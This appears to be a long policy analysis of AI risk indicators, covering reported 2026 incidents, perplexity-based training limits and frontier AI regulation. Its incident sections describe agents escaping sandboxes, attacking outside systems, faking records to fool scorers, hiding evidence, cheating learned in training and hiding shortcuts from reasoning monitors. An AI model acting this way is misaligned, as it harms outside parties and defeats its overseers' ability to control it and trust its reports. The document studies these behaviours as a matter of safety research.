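Breakouts could serve as an intermediate outcome for testing safety indicators. If models that score badly on some measure before release later break out more often, the measure predicts breakouts. It would also predict loss of control only if breakouts and loss of control have the same causes. Refinery injuries and explosions, for example, mostly had different causes.

METR came closest to predicting the summer's events. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. It concluded that these agents could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not make them hard to shut down. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR also documented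 44 cases of agents acting against their users' intentions, some of which involved escaping from test environments or hiding evidence.

Three of the four companies later disclosed incidents, so the warning was good. But METR reached a single conclusion about the whole group and tried to avoid inviting comparisons between companies, so its report can't show whether any measurement distinguishes more dangerous models from less dangerous ones.

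In its alignment assessment of the four incidents, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". The audits had found milder forms of the same behavior, such as a model searching for users' credentials. But Anthropic had never tested a model on a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs about whether the targets were real.

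At OpenAI, the clearest warnings came from daily operations. A team saw agents using the message board and the internet in late May. On 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious activity, and the staff on call decided the test could continue. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the shared system. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the message board, but by 8 July the agents had set up another.

OpenAI also had software that checks models' written reasoning for misbehavior, but did not run it on this test. The company says the software's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI had improved its monitoring with hindsight, so this is weak evidence that the software would catch a different kind of incident.

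### Testing the models again afterwards

After the incidents, Anthropic built simulations of similar situations and ran eight of its models through them. The first measured how often a model did something severely harmful in a hacking exercise it couldn't solve within the rules. The second measured how often a model tried to leave its sandbox, the sealed environment in which it was working:

| Model | Known incident | Severely harmful act | Attempt to leave sandbox |
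|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Yes (early version) | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | No | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | Yes | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | No | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | Yes | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | No | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | No | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | No | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5 stands out in the hacking exercise, but the exercise otherwise doesn't separate the models. There are 15 ways to pair a model that had an incident with one that didn't, and the model with the incident has the higher rate in only 7 of them. That is about what chance would produce, even though Anthropic designed the exercise with the incidents in mind. The sandbox measure does better, ranking the model with the incident higher in 12 of the 15 pairs, but a random ordering would do at least that well one time in eight.

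The comparison may also be unfair to both measures, because some models without an incident may never have run in a faulty environment. In the hacking exercise, whenever a model did something severely harmful, it had described the situation as at least partly fake. That belief was correct, because the exercise was a simulation, so the rates may not carry over to real systems.

### What a proper test would need

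A fair test would use scores recorded before each model's release, so that nobody could adjust the measure to fit the incidents. It would also need a fixed definition of an incident, because the definition changes which company had more. If each agent that attacked an outside system counts separately, OpenAI had 700 in the Hugging Face breach and Anthropic had seven across four episodes. If each episode counts once, OpenAI had one and Anthropic had four.

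The incident rate depends as much on which runs are counted as on how an incident is defined. Anthropic's first review found incidents in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500. The company later searched 481 million transcripts, including training and many tasks other than hacking, and found no further incidents as serious. Seven runs in 481 million is 1 in 69 million, a rate almost 3,000 times lower. Neither rate accounts for the length of a run, and the runs with incidents lasted 10 to 34 hours.

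Agent-hours would be a better measure of exposure. If one model has four incidents in 2 million agent-hours and another has two in 200,000, the second has half as many incidents but five times the rate per hour. A fair comparison would also separate hours by type of task and by safeguards. OpenAI found that its model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's software and standing instructions.

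How often a model cheats is a plausible leading indicator, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face to cheat on a test. In early December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. According to the tracker and a December 2026 report on it by the news site East Money, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs across 25 scenarios, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. But the developers named none of these five models in their accounts of the summer's incidents, so the tracker can be tested only against future incidents.

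If incidents were proportional to cheating and all five models ran for the same number of hours, the two worst cheaters would have about 90% of the incidents. Seven incidents would then usually be enough to show that those two models are more dangerous than the other three. They wouldn't show that cheating is the reason, because the two may have something else in common, such as weaker safety training. Testing whether cheating predicts incidents in general requires more models, however many incidents these five have.

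Suppose that six models eventually have both a cheating rate and a reliable incident rate, and that the correlation r between the two is 0.8. Statisticians usually calculate the uncertainty of a correlation on a transformed scale:

$$z = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad \text{standard error} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}.$$

With r = 0.8 and n = 6 models, z is 1.10 and its standard error is 0.58. The 95% interval for z runs from −0.03 to 2.23, which converts back to a correlation between about −0.03 and 0.98. The indicator might be nearly perfect or useless. More models narrow the range:

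| Models | 95% interval for a correlation of 0.8 |
|---|---|
| 6 | −0.03 to 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.34 to 0.95 |
| 20 | 0.55 to 0.92 |
| 50 | 0.67 to 0.88 |

These intervals assume independent models. Models from the same developer tend to share faults, so the true uncertainty would be larger.

### What incident counts measure

Public databases show a rising number of AI incidents. *AI companies shouldn't wait for failure to build safeguards* (Wray, 2026) reports that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index gives 233 documented incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025. This 55% increase is far too large to be chance, but the counts aren't adjusted for how much people used AI. If use doubled from 2024 to 2025, the number of incidents per use fell by 22%.

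The number of incidents found also depends on how hard people look. The January incident at Anthropic was missing from every count until August, and Anthropic began looking only because OpenAI had disclosed its own breach. As with refinery injuries, a high count may only reflect honest reporting. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* points out that silence from other developers doesn't mean they have had no incidents.

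Even a well-publicized event can be hard to count. The OECD's AI incident monitor appears to have logged the Meta breach twice on 6 August. *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (OECD, 2026) mentions unauthorized changes to the other company's system, while *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (OECD, 2026) reports no damage. Anyone counting the entries would get two incidents of different severity.

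AI also lacks a severity scale like the one for nuclear near-accidents, which estimates the probability that an event would have ended in core damage. The nearest equivalent is a personal judgement by Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, who wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". This describes how far the agents' behavior had progressed, not the probability of takeover. Converting it to a probability would require a causal model of the remaining steps.

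### Below California's reporting threshold

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The deadline is 24 hours when an incident puts people in immediate danger of being killed or badly hurt (McGuireWoods, 2025). At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the office said the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported.

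The law covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. It also covers dangerously deceptive behavior by a model, except during a safety evaluation. The breach injured nobody and happened during an evaluation. The office added that the law was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

Under a similar rule, a nuclear regulator would hear about meltdowns but not about failed backup generators. From 2027 the state will publish yearly figures on the incidents developers do report, but only in anonymous, combined form, so outside researchers could not use them to match an incident to a model's earlier test scores.

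In September, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organization, proposed changes in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. The paper recommends requiring developers to report near misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also calls for independent investigations of serious cases, rules on what data developers must keep, better ways to identify which agent did what, and some legal protection for companies that report early and candidly. OpenAI notified EU authorities of the breach, but GovAI notes that the EU's rules don't require an independent investigation either.

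These changes would give researchers more incidents to study and make it easier to link each one to a model. Calculating incident rates would still require developers to disclose agent-hours, which GovAI's main recommendations do not include. METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and let outside researchers rerun the models involved, partly to find out whether those models would have gone further in other circumstances.

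Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, point out that no standards exist for AI incidents and that New York's new law gives some companies reasons to avoid reporting. Wider reporting duties could strengthen those reasons and could also cause a jump in recorded incidents unrelated to the models. A fair comparison of incident counts would therefore have to start after the rules had settled.

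### Faulty tests or early signs of losing control

Some observers think the incidents mainly reflect badly built tests. The security engineer Marius Horatau argues in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* (2026) that OpenAI gave every agent access to a shared component connected to the network, a basic mistake engineers have known about for decades. The tests also put unusual pressure on the agents. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI and Anthropic ran the tests without safeguards that protect their public products, and both have since tightened isolation and monitoring. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been sealed as intended.

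That explains how the agents got out, but not why they then attacked real companies. In July, Anthropic called its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" because the models had apparently believed that everything was simulated. It changed its assessment after further experiments in which researchers edited the transcript to make it clearer that the internet was real. Mythos 5 carried on much as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to recklessness and to a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way lets the model continue.

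Another experiment by Anthropic supports the idea that cheating learned in training is a deeper cause. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a model that researchers deliberately trained on 80 flawed exercises that rewarded cheating. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face incident, that model carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of eight ordinary Claude models did so. OpenAI likewise found that its agents probed their surroundings for ways around the rules more and more often during training, and that training had sometimes rewarded this. If cheating learned in training makes models willing to attack outside systems, repairing one test environment won't remove the cause.

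For loss of control, AI systems would have to be reckless, pursue aims beyond a single task, and hide those aims from people. Anthropic found no sign of the last two in its incidents, each of which involved one agent working alone. In the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's agents cooperated in large numbers, and some gave up their own tasks to help the group. About 7% of the transcripts that Cotra's team examined contained faked records of what an agent had done. The agents meant to fool the scoring program, but people would have read the same records. The breach therefore shares more steps with loss of control than Anthropic's incidents do, and counting them all as the same kind of event makes little sense.

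If poor test environments were the main cause, attacks on outside systems should nearly disappear once developers seal those environments. If the cause is what models learn in training, agents should keep trying to get out, even during ordinary work, and monitoring should detect failed attempts too. Anthropic has seen some evidence for each explanation. After the incidents, it searched its recent internal tests and found several in which models had taken advantage of faulty isolation, but none in which a model had compromised an outside system.

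Cotra expects that by about the end of February 2027, leading agents will probably be able to set up a hidden rogue deployment inside an AI company. METR tentatively planned to repeat its assessment in late 2026, which could show whether agents are approaching that ability. It would be harder to establish whether they have used it, because a deployment that stayed hidden would not be included in the incident count.

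## Perplexity as a limit on AI capability: whether an indicator holds for the next model

Incident records describe existing models, but a safety limit has to work for models that nobody has built yet. Whoever sets the limit must therefore assume that an indicator reading will mean the same thing for the next model as it did for the last. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed limits based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The debate that followed produced unusually good data on whether that assumption holds.

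### How to calculate perplexity

Developers begin by training a model to predict the next token across an enormous amount of text, which they call pretraining. To see how well it has learned, they give it a passage it has never seen and record the probability it assigned to each token that came next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains this with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose the model gives "really" a probability of 0.1, "like" 0.5 and "chocolate" 0.02. The average of the negative logarithms is

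$$\frac{-\ln 0.1 - \ln 0.5 - \ln 0.02}{3} = \frac{2.30 + 0.69 + 3.91}{3} \approx 2.30.$$

This average is the log-perplexity, or loss. The perplexity is e^2.30, or about 10, so the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Lower values of either measure mean better predictions.

OpenAI measures loss on its own unpublished code, which is much easier to predict than conversation. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76. These losses correspond to perplexities of 2.7 and 2.1.

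### OpenAI's proposal and the recent acceleration

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argued that AI's abilities come mainly from better prediction, so developers could use perplexity as a shared measure. He suggests "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", with developers not crossing the first limit until they reach a concrete milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes this passage in full.

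Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be and thinks developers may not be testing for them yet. This uncertainty favors a general measure such as loss, because developers can limit it without guessing which ability will turn out to be dangerous. But it also means that nobody knows how dangerous a model with a given loss would be.

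OpenAI published the loss of 13 models with the proposal. METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to these data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. From a loss of 0.76, reaching Pachocki's range would take five or six months at the recent pace and about three years at the earlier one.

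It isn't clear that the recent pace will last. According to *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong post (gw, 2026), OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, some of the drop reflects catching up, and the line would flatten again once that research was used up. gw isn't certain of this explanation but treats it as the default unless a better one appears.

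The measurements are also open to doubt. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the AI blog Don't Worry About the Vase, notes that GPT-4o divides text into tokens differently from GPT-4, and that OpenAI may not have corrected for this. It also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the graph is an artifact, and that OpenAI acknowledges using only a small amount of test data.

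How a system divides text into tokens matters even more when comparing companies. Suppose two companies' models predict a passage equally well, each with a total negative log probability of 900. If one divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,200, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.75, and the second model seems far more advanced. Davidmanheim says that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a limit on loss per token would stop Anthropic first. Developers can fix this by dividing by the number of characters instead, if they also test on the same text.

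### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and published its own loss curve. He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. But developers then train the model further with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good results on tasks such as writing code, and loss doesn't measure what this adds.

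Kaplan supported this with scores on Anthropic's internal capability index, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, sets beside each model's loss:

| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. A limit at a loss of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Anthropic saw the same pattern in Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

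An outside capability index shows the same pattern. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, around the time that developers turned to reinforcement learning and models that reason at length before answering. But OpenAI's loss barely moved between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 in late 2025, so anyone who watched only loss would have missed most of the progress.

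Kaplan also objected that developers could game the measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite, because it gives some real tokens a probability of zero, yet it could be extremely capable. A subtler version would be hard to spot. If a model gave one token in every 100 a probability of 1 in a million instead of 1 in 2, its loss would rise by

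$$\frac{\ln 500{,}000}{100} \approx 0.13.$$

That would cancel about ten months of progress at the recent pace, and the model might be almost as useful as before if the tokens were unimportant. Larsen and colleagues think competent auditors would catch the obvious tricks, but that it may be unclear whether some changes, such as a new training objective, count as gaming.

Kaplan also objects that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". The breakouts of 2026 partly support this, since OpenAI and Anthropic both found evidence that rewarding cheating in training had made their models more willing to break rules. Kaplan would rather combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research.

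The two sides are closer than this suggests. Pachocki had proposed other measurements alongside perplexity and, according to Larsen and colleagues, had already listed advances outside pretraining as a problem. The disagreement is about how much a limit on loss would achieve by itself.

The best estimate of how much models improve at a fixed loss comes from open-weight models. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* measured the loss of the pretrained versions of 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, correcting for differences in tokens. It then used loss and release date to predict each finished model's score on Epoch AI's index. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). That is 52% of the rate at which the best open-weight models were improving, so a freeze on loss would have removed about half of the progress.

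The estimate was similar whether Ivanov measured loss on code, web pages or other text, which partly answers the complaint that OpenAI tests only on code. But these companies were also free to improve pretraining. Under a perplexity limit, they would move staff and computing power to whatever remained unrestricted, and scores at a fixed loss might then rise faster than 6.9 points a year. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models.

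### The transfer assumption

An indicator transfers to a new model if the probability of harm at a given reading stays the same:

$$P(\text{harm} \mid \text{reading } r, \text{ next model}) = P(\text{harm} \mid \text{reading } r, \text{ last model}).$$

An indicator holds for the next model only if, once its reading is known, the risk of harm doesn't depend on which model produced the reading. Prentice's condition for a surrogate in medicine has the same form, with treatment in place of model. Nobody can check directly whether an indicator meets the condition for catastrophes. But harm depends partly on ability, and in Kaplan's figures, ability at a loss of 0.904 changed considerably between GPT-4o and o1.

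Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim worked out when causal theory permits such a transfer, which they call transportability. Their *External Validity* (2014) imagines a trial of a treatment in Los Angeles and asks what the treatment would do in New York, where people's ages are different. The analyst draws a diagram of what causes what and marks every part that may differ between the cities. If only the mix of ages differs, and the treatment works equally well in both cities for people of the same age, the Los Angeles results need only a new set of weights:

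$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\, P^*(z).$$

Here y is the outcome, z is age and the asterisk marks New York. The expression do(x) means somebody sets the treatment instead of observing who receives it.

For perplexity, the training that follows pretraining could play the part of age. Suppose that, among past models with a certain loss, 2% of those with light further training caused some serious harm, compared with 10% of those with heavy further training. If four in five had light training, the overall rate was

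$$0.8 \times 2\% + 0.2 \times 10\% = 3.6\%.$$

If every new model gets heavy training, the rate at the same loss becomes 10%. A prediction based only on the loss will then be wrong by almost a factor of three, though an analyst who knows both rates and the new mix can correct it.

New capabilities can make the correction impossible. If the next model has a kind of training that no earlier model had, the record contains no rate for it to reweight. A new ability may also create a new route to harm. For example, a model that can break into a network unaided can do damage that was impossible for earlier models that could only describe how. The diagram drawn for the older models doesn't include that route, and more data about those models won't reveal it. Pearl and Bareinboim's method shows which assumptions would justify a transfer, but someone still has to know enough about the new model to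 establish that those assumptions hold.

A limit makes the problem harder because it changes why a model has a given loss. Past models had that loss because their developers could do no better at the time. Under a limit, developers would hold a model at that loss and look for other ways to improve it. As with the heart drugs in CAST, a relation observed without intervention may not hold after one.

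### What five good generations would show

If an indicator has worked for every model so far, that record may be reason enough to trust it for the next one, even without a causal argument. Littlewood and Strigini considered this kind of reasoning in a 1993 article on flight software, asking how much a company's earlier successes should count in favor of its new product.

Let p be the unknown probability that any one product succeeds, and suppose that all values of p are equally likely at the start. After n successes in n products, the probability that the next one succeeds is

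$$\frac{\int_0^1 p^{\,n+1}\,dp}{\int_0^1 p^{\,n}\,dp} = \frac{n+1}{n+2}.$$

If an indicator has held for five generations of models, the chance that it will hold for the sixth is therefore 6/7, or 86%. The chance that it will hold for all of the next five is 6/11, or 55%. A 95% chance of holding for the next generation requires 18 successes in a row, which would take nine years at two generations a year. A 99% chance requires 98 successes in a row.

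These figures depend on a blank prior, and a developer may well have reasons for more confidence, such as the new model's close resemblance to the old ones. But the formula already assumes that the products are exchangeable, and Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that no measure of similarity between products exists. A developer who knows that two models share an architecture and most of their training data therefore cannot calculate whether this justifies raising the figure from 86% to 95%. Nor can anyone calculate how far to lower it when a new model is obviously different.

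Developers also have to be able to tell when an indicator has predicted correctly. They can soon find out whether loss predicted a new model's abilities. But if an indicator is supposed to predict catastrophes, five models without a catastrophe do not count as five correct predictions, because a useless indicator would probably have the same record.

### Indicators that stopped working

Benchmarks usually lose their value because models get too good at them. Once scores approach 100%, a test is saturated and can't distinguish a strong model from a much stronger one. Suppose scores follow the S-shaped logistic curve common in educational testing, and a model improves by four equal steps of ability. If the first step raises its score from 5% to 28%, the next three raise it to 74%, 96% and 99%. The second step adds 46 points, while the last adds about four before rounding, or fewer than two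 problems on a 40-problem test. A developer who had learned to treat a four-point gain as trivial would overlook an improvement in ability as large as each of the earlier ones.

A forecast based on one generation of models may also fail for the next. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* pooled well over a hundred runs on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, by models from around the time of GPT-5. It estimated that these models would solve less than 70% of the problems, even if a problem counted as solved whenever any run had solved it. The estimate was careful, but it was not an upper bound for later models.

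Developers can write harder tests, but a new test starts with no record linking its scores to anything else. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Unlike a test score, loss has no upper limit of 100% to reach. It does have a floor, because no model can predict text perfectly, but nobody knows where that floor is.

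A change in training can break an indicator even if the model's capability stays the same. Suppose a model takes forbidden shortcuts in 40 tasks out of 100 and mentions them in its written reasoning in 30 of those. Its developer then penalizes it whenever the reasoning mentions a shortcut. The model might learn to stop mentioning shortcuts rather than stop taking them, so that it still takes them in 40 tasks but mentions them in only 10. Someone who counted shortcuts by reading the reasoning would wrongly conclude that cheating had fallen by two-thirds.

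Test results also transfer less well to the next model when models can recognize tests, because the gap between their behavior in tests and in ordinary use may widen while the score stays the same. Pachocki expects models to become more aware of being tested as loss falls further.

### Recalibrating in small steps

Despite these failures, a limit might still work if, with each new model, developers measured its abilities, updated the relation between loss and ability, and moved the limit accordingly. Larsen and colleagues defend OpenAI's proposal partly on these grounds. They think it is incomplete and can be gamed, but they expect people to notice the worst abuses and amend the standard.

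Some relations have been steady enough for this to work. *Scaling with Collapse* (2025) found that the loss curves of models of different sizes fall onto a single curve after a simple rescaling, which lets developers use small models to predict how a large one will train. This requires adjusting the training settings to the model's size in a particular way. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) and *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) both link lower loss to greater ability to solve problems without written reasoning, although changes in architecture can also improve that ability.

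Ivanov's data are encouraging in the same way. The relation between loss and ability drifted, but loss and release date together accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. If the drift stays near 6.9 points a year, a developer's predictions will be off by at most about 1.7 points with recalibration every three months, or 6.9 points with recalibration once a year.

Averages like that can hide a jump. If Anthropic's index and Epoch AI's have similar scales, the 15.5 points between GPT-4o and o1 equal more than two years of drift at Ivanov's rate. Recalibration, however frequent, would not have predicted the jump, because the loss had not changed. Developers therefore can't use loss to tell whether the next model will differ only slightly from the last. They need some other measure of how similar the two models are, which Littlewood and Strigini found missing.

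A limit on loss could also make the eventual step in capability larger, because companies would keep discovering better training methods that they were not allowed to use fully. Larsen and colleagues warn that a company could catch up very quickly once the limit was relaxed or broken. They would prefer to restrict this accumulation of methods too, but they still think a delay is worthwhile.

Recalibrating every few months would update only the relation between loss and ability. Releasing a model without a catastrophe provides little or no new data on the relation between ability and catastrophe, so developers would still have to estimate that relation using a causal model or a panel of experts.

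## What frontier AI rules ask of risk indicators, and what can be shown

Nobody has measured how a model's abilities relate to the chance of a catastrophe, but AI companies still have to decide what test score is too high. Rules on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) mostly let the companies decide and require them to explain how they do it. Neither the EU's code of practice nor California's law requires evidence that a score tracks the probability of harm.

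### The EU code of practice

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the most detailed requirements. The code is voluntary, but companies can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For each serious risk, such as help with biological weapons, a company must estimate the probability and severity of harm. It must also define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one above the model's current level. The company must explain why its tiers keep the risk acceptable, and add a safety margin.

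Companies choose how much risk to accept. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, the main constraint is that they must set their risk tiers in advance, so they can't loosen them just before a release.

The code lets a company express its risk estimate as a label, such as "moderate" or "unlikely", instead of a number. No record of outcomes could prove such a label wrong unless the company says what frequency it stands for.

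The code is stricter about tests, which must have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. The glossary in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the text, says an externally valid test is "suitably calibrated" to serve as a proxy for the model's behavior outside the test. This definition covers what the model does but not how often harm follows, so a hacking test could meet it if the model hacks equally well outside the test, even if nobody knows how many attacks would result. A company may demonstrate external validity by documenting how the test differs from real conditions, without measuring how much the differences matter.

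The code comes closest to validation against outcomes in its rules on the safety margin, which must take into account the "historical accuracy of similar assessments", among other things. Companies can build a track record for predictions of ability or common misbehavior, as OpenAI did when it compared its forecasts with real ChatGPT conversations, but they have none for predictions of catastrophes.

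The code also relies on indicators to decide which models need less scrutiny. A company can skip outside evaluation of a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. To qualify, the new model must score no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, and the company must know of no difference that could materially raise the risk. A model already on the market when the code came out can serve as the reference without a full assessment, provided the company knows enough about it and has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The exemption rests on the assumption that evidence of the reference model's safety also applies to the new model. Its safeguards are sensible, but a benchmark can't reveal a new route to harm that it wasn't designed to test.

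### California, New York and Congress

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires less detail. It applies in full to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a framework describing their approach to "defining and assessing thresholds" for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, according to the explainer *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. A developer can satisfy that wording by describing a method, even if the method does not work. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes the law's definition, which requires the risk to be "foreseeable and material", but the law sets no probability at which a risk becomes material.

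An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits starting in 2030. Legislators removed that requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to a committee analysis from the California State Assembly.

In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) defend the law as a way to gather evidence. Acting too early could lock in ineffective rules, and waiting could leave people exposed, so California lets companies design their own methods, requires them to disclose the evidence, and gives government bodies a role in checking it. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. Singer and colleagues acknowledge that California still needs to strengthen its ability to evaluate. What the state learns will also depend on what companies report, and the Hugging Face breach fell below the state's reporting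 threshold.

Three major proposals in Congress would go further by creating a regulator in the Commerce Department and letting the government block dangerous models. They are Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before the release of an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies. None had become law by 4 December 2026, according to the news site Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). If any passed, a regulator might have to justify blocking a model on the basis of a test score, and the company would have good reason to ask what the score predicts.

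### How SaferAI scored the companies' frameworks

The frameworks that these rules rely on are mostly vague. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a SaferAI study, scored 12 of them on 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Indicators and thresholds come under "risk analysis and evaluation":

| Company | Overall score | Risk analysis and evaluation |
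|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 16% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 5% |

Small differences mean little, because the scoring involves judgement. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, and Anthropic has replaced the version scored here.

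Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta scored highest, at 50% each, for describing indicator thresholds in words. Eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or less for giving numerical thresholds. A typical threshold was "meaningful uplift", with no definition of how much help counts as meaningful. OpenAI gave one of the few numerical thresholds, for AI that speeds up AI research. A model reaches it by producing a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time that took in 2024, and keeping up that pace for several months.

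No company set a numerical standard for its safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get around them. Ten of the 12 barely considered changes outside the model, such as attackers becoming more skilled, although these can raise the risk even when the model's test score stays the same.

The most basic gap concerns how much risk a company will tolerate. In principle, a threshold r* follows from the highest probability of catastrophe that the company accepts:

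$$P(\text{catastrophe} \mid \text{reading } r^*) = \text{highest acceptable probability}.$$

No company has stated how high a probability of catastrophic harm it would accept. xAI and OpenAI specify only the size of the harm. xAI wants to avoid certain kinds of attack that cause more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and OpenAI sets its level at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Nobody has validated the relation between the indicators and the probability of such harm, either. A threshold chosen without a stated acceptable probability or a validated relation can still be sensible, but nobody can derive it or show that it is wrong.

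Even a perfect score wouldn't validate an indicator, because Stelling and colleagues checked whether a framework contained the right commitments, not whether they were well designed. A company could score well with a threshold that is far too high. A framework that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54% overall, three times the median, but only 39% for risk analysis and evaluation, the lowest of the four areas.

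The law may also discourage companies from setting precise thresholds. California can fine a company up to $1 million for violating its own framework, and a numerical threshold is much easier to violate than a vague one. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025, the company released Grok 4, whose hacking abilities exceeded them, and in August it removed the thresholds from the final version.

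*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) sorts unsolved problems by whether scientists disagree, AI practice conflicts with established risk management, or companies haven't applied what is already agreed. Much of the gap between the median and 54% looks like a failure to apply what is agreed, since at least one company has already done each of the things the others lack. The missing link between indicators and catastrophes is a scientific problem. Ziosi and colleagues find open problems at every stage of risk management, including estimating likelihood and deciding what risk to accept. They also consider methods for anticipating misuse immature, because what a model can do depends on its instructions, its tools and the systems around it.

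### How a safety case treats an untestable indicator

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. British nuclear regulators began using safety cases in 1965. The argument starts from a main claim and breaks it into smaller claims until each is supported by evidence. An indicator is one piece of that evidence, so the case should state every assumption that links a test score to the conclusion that a model is safe to release.

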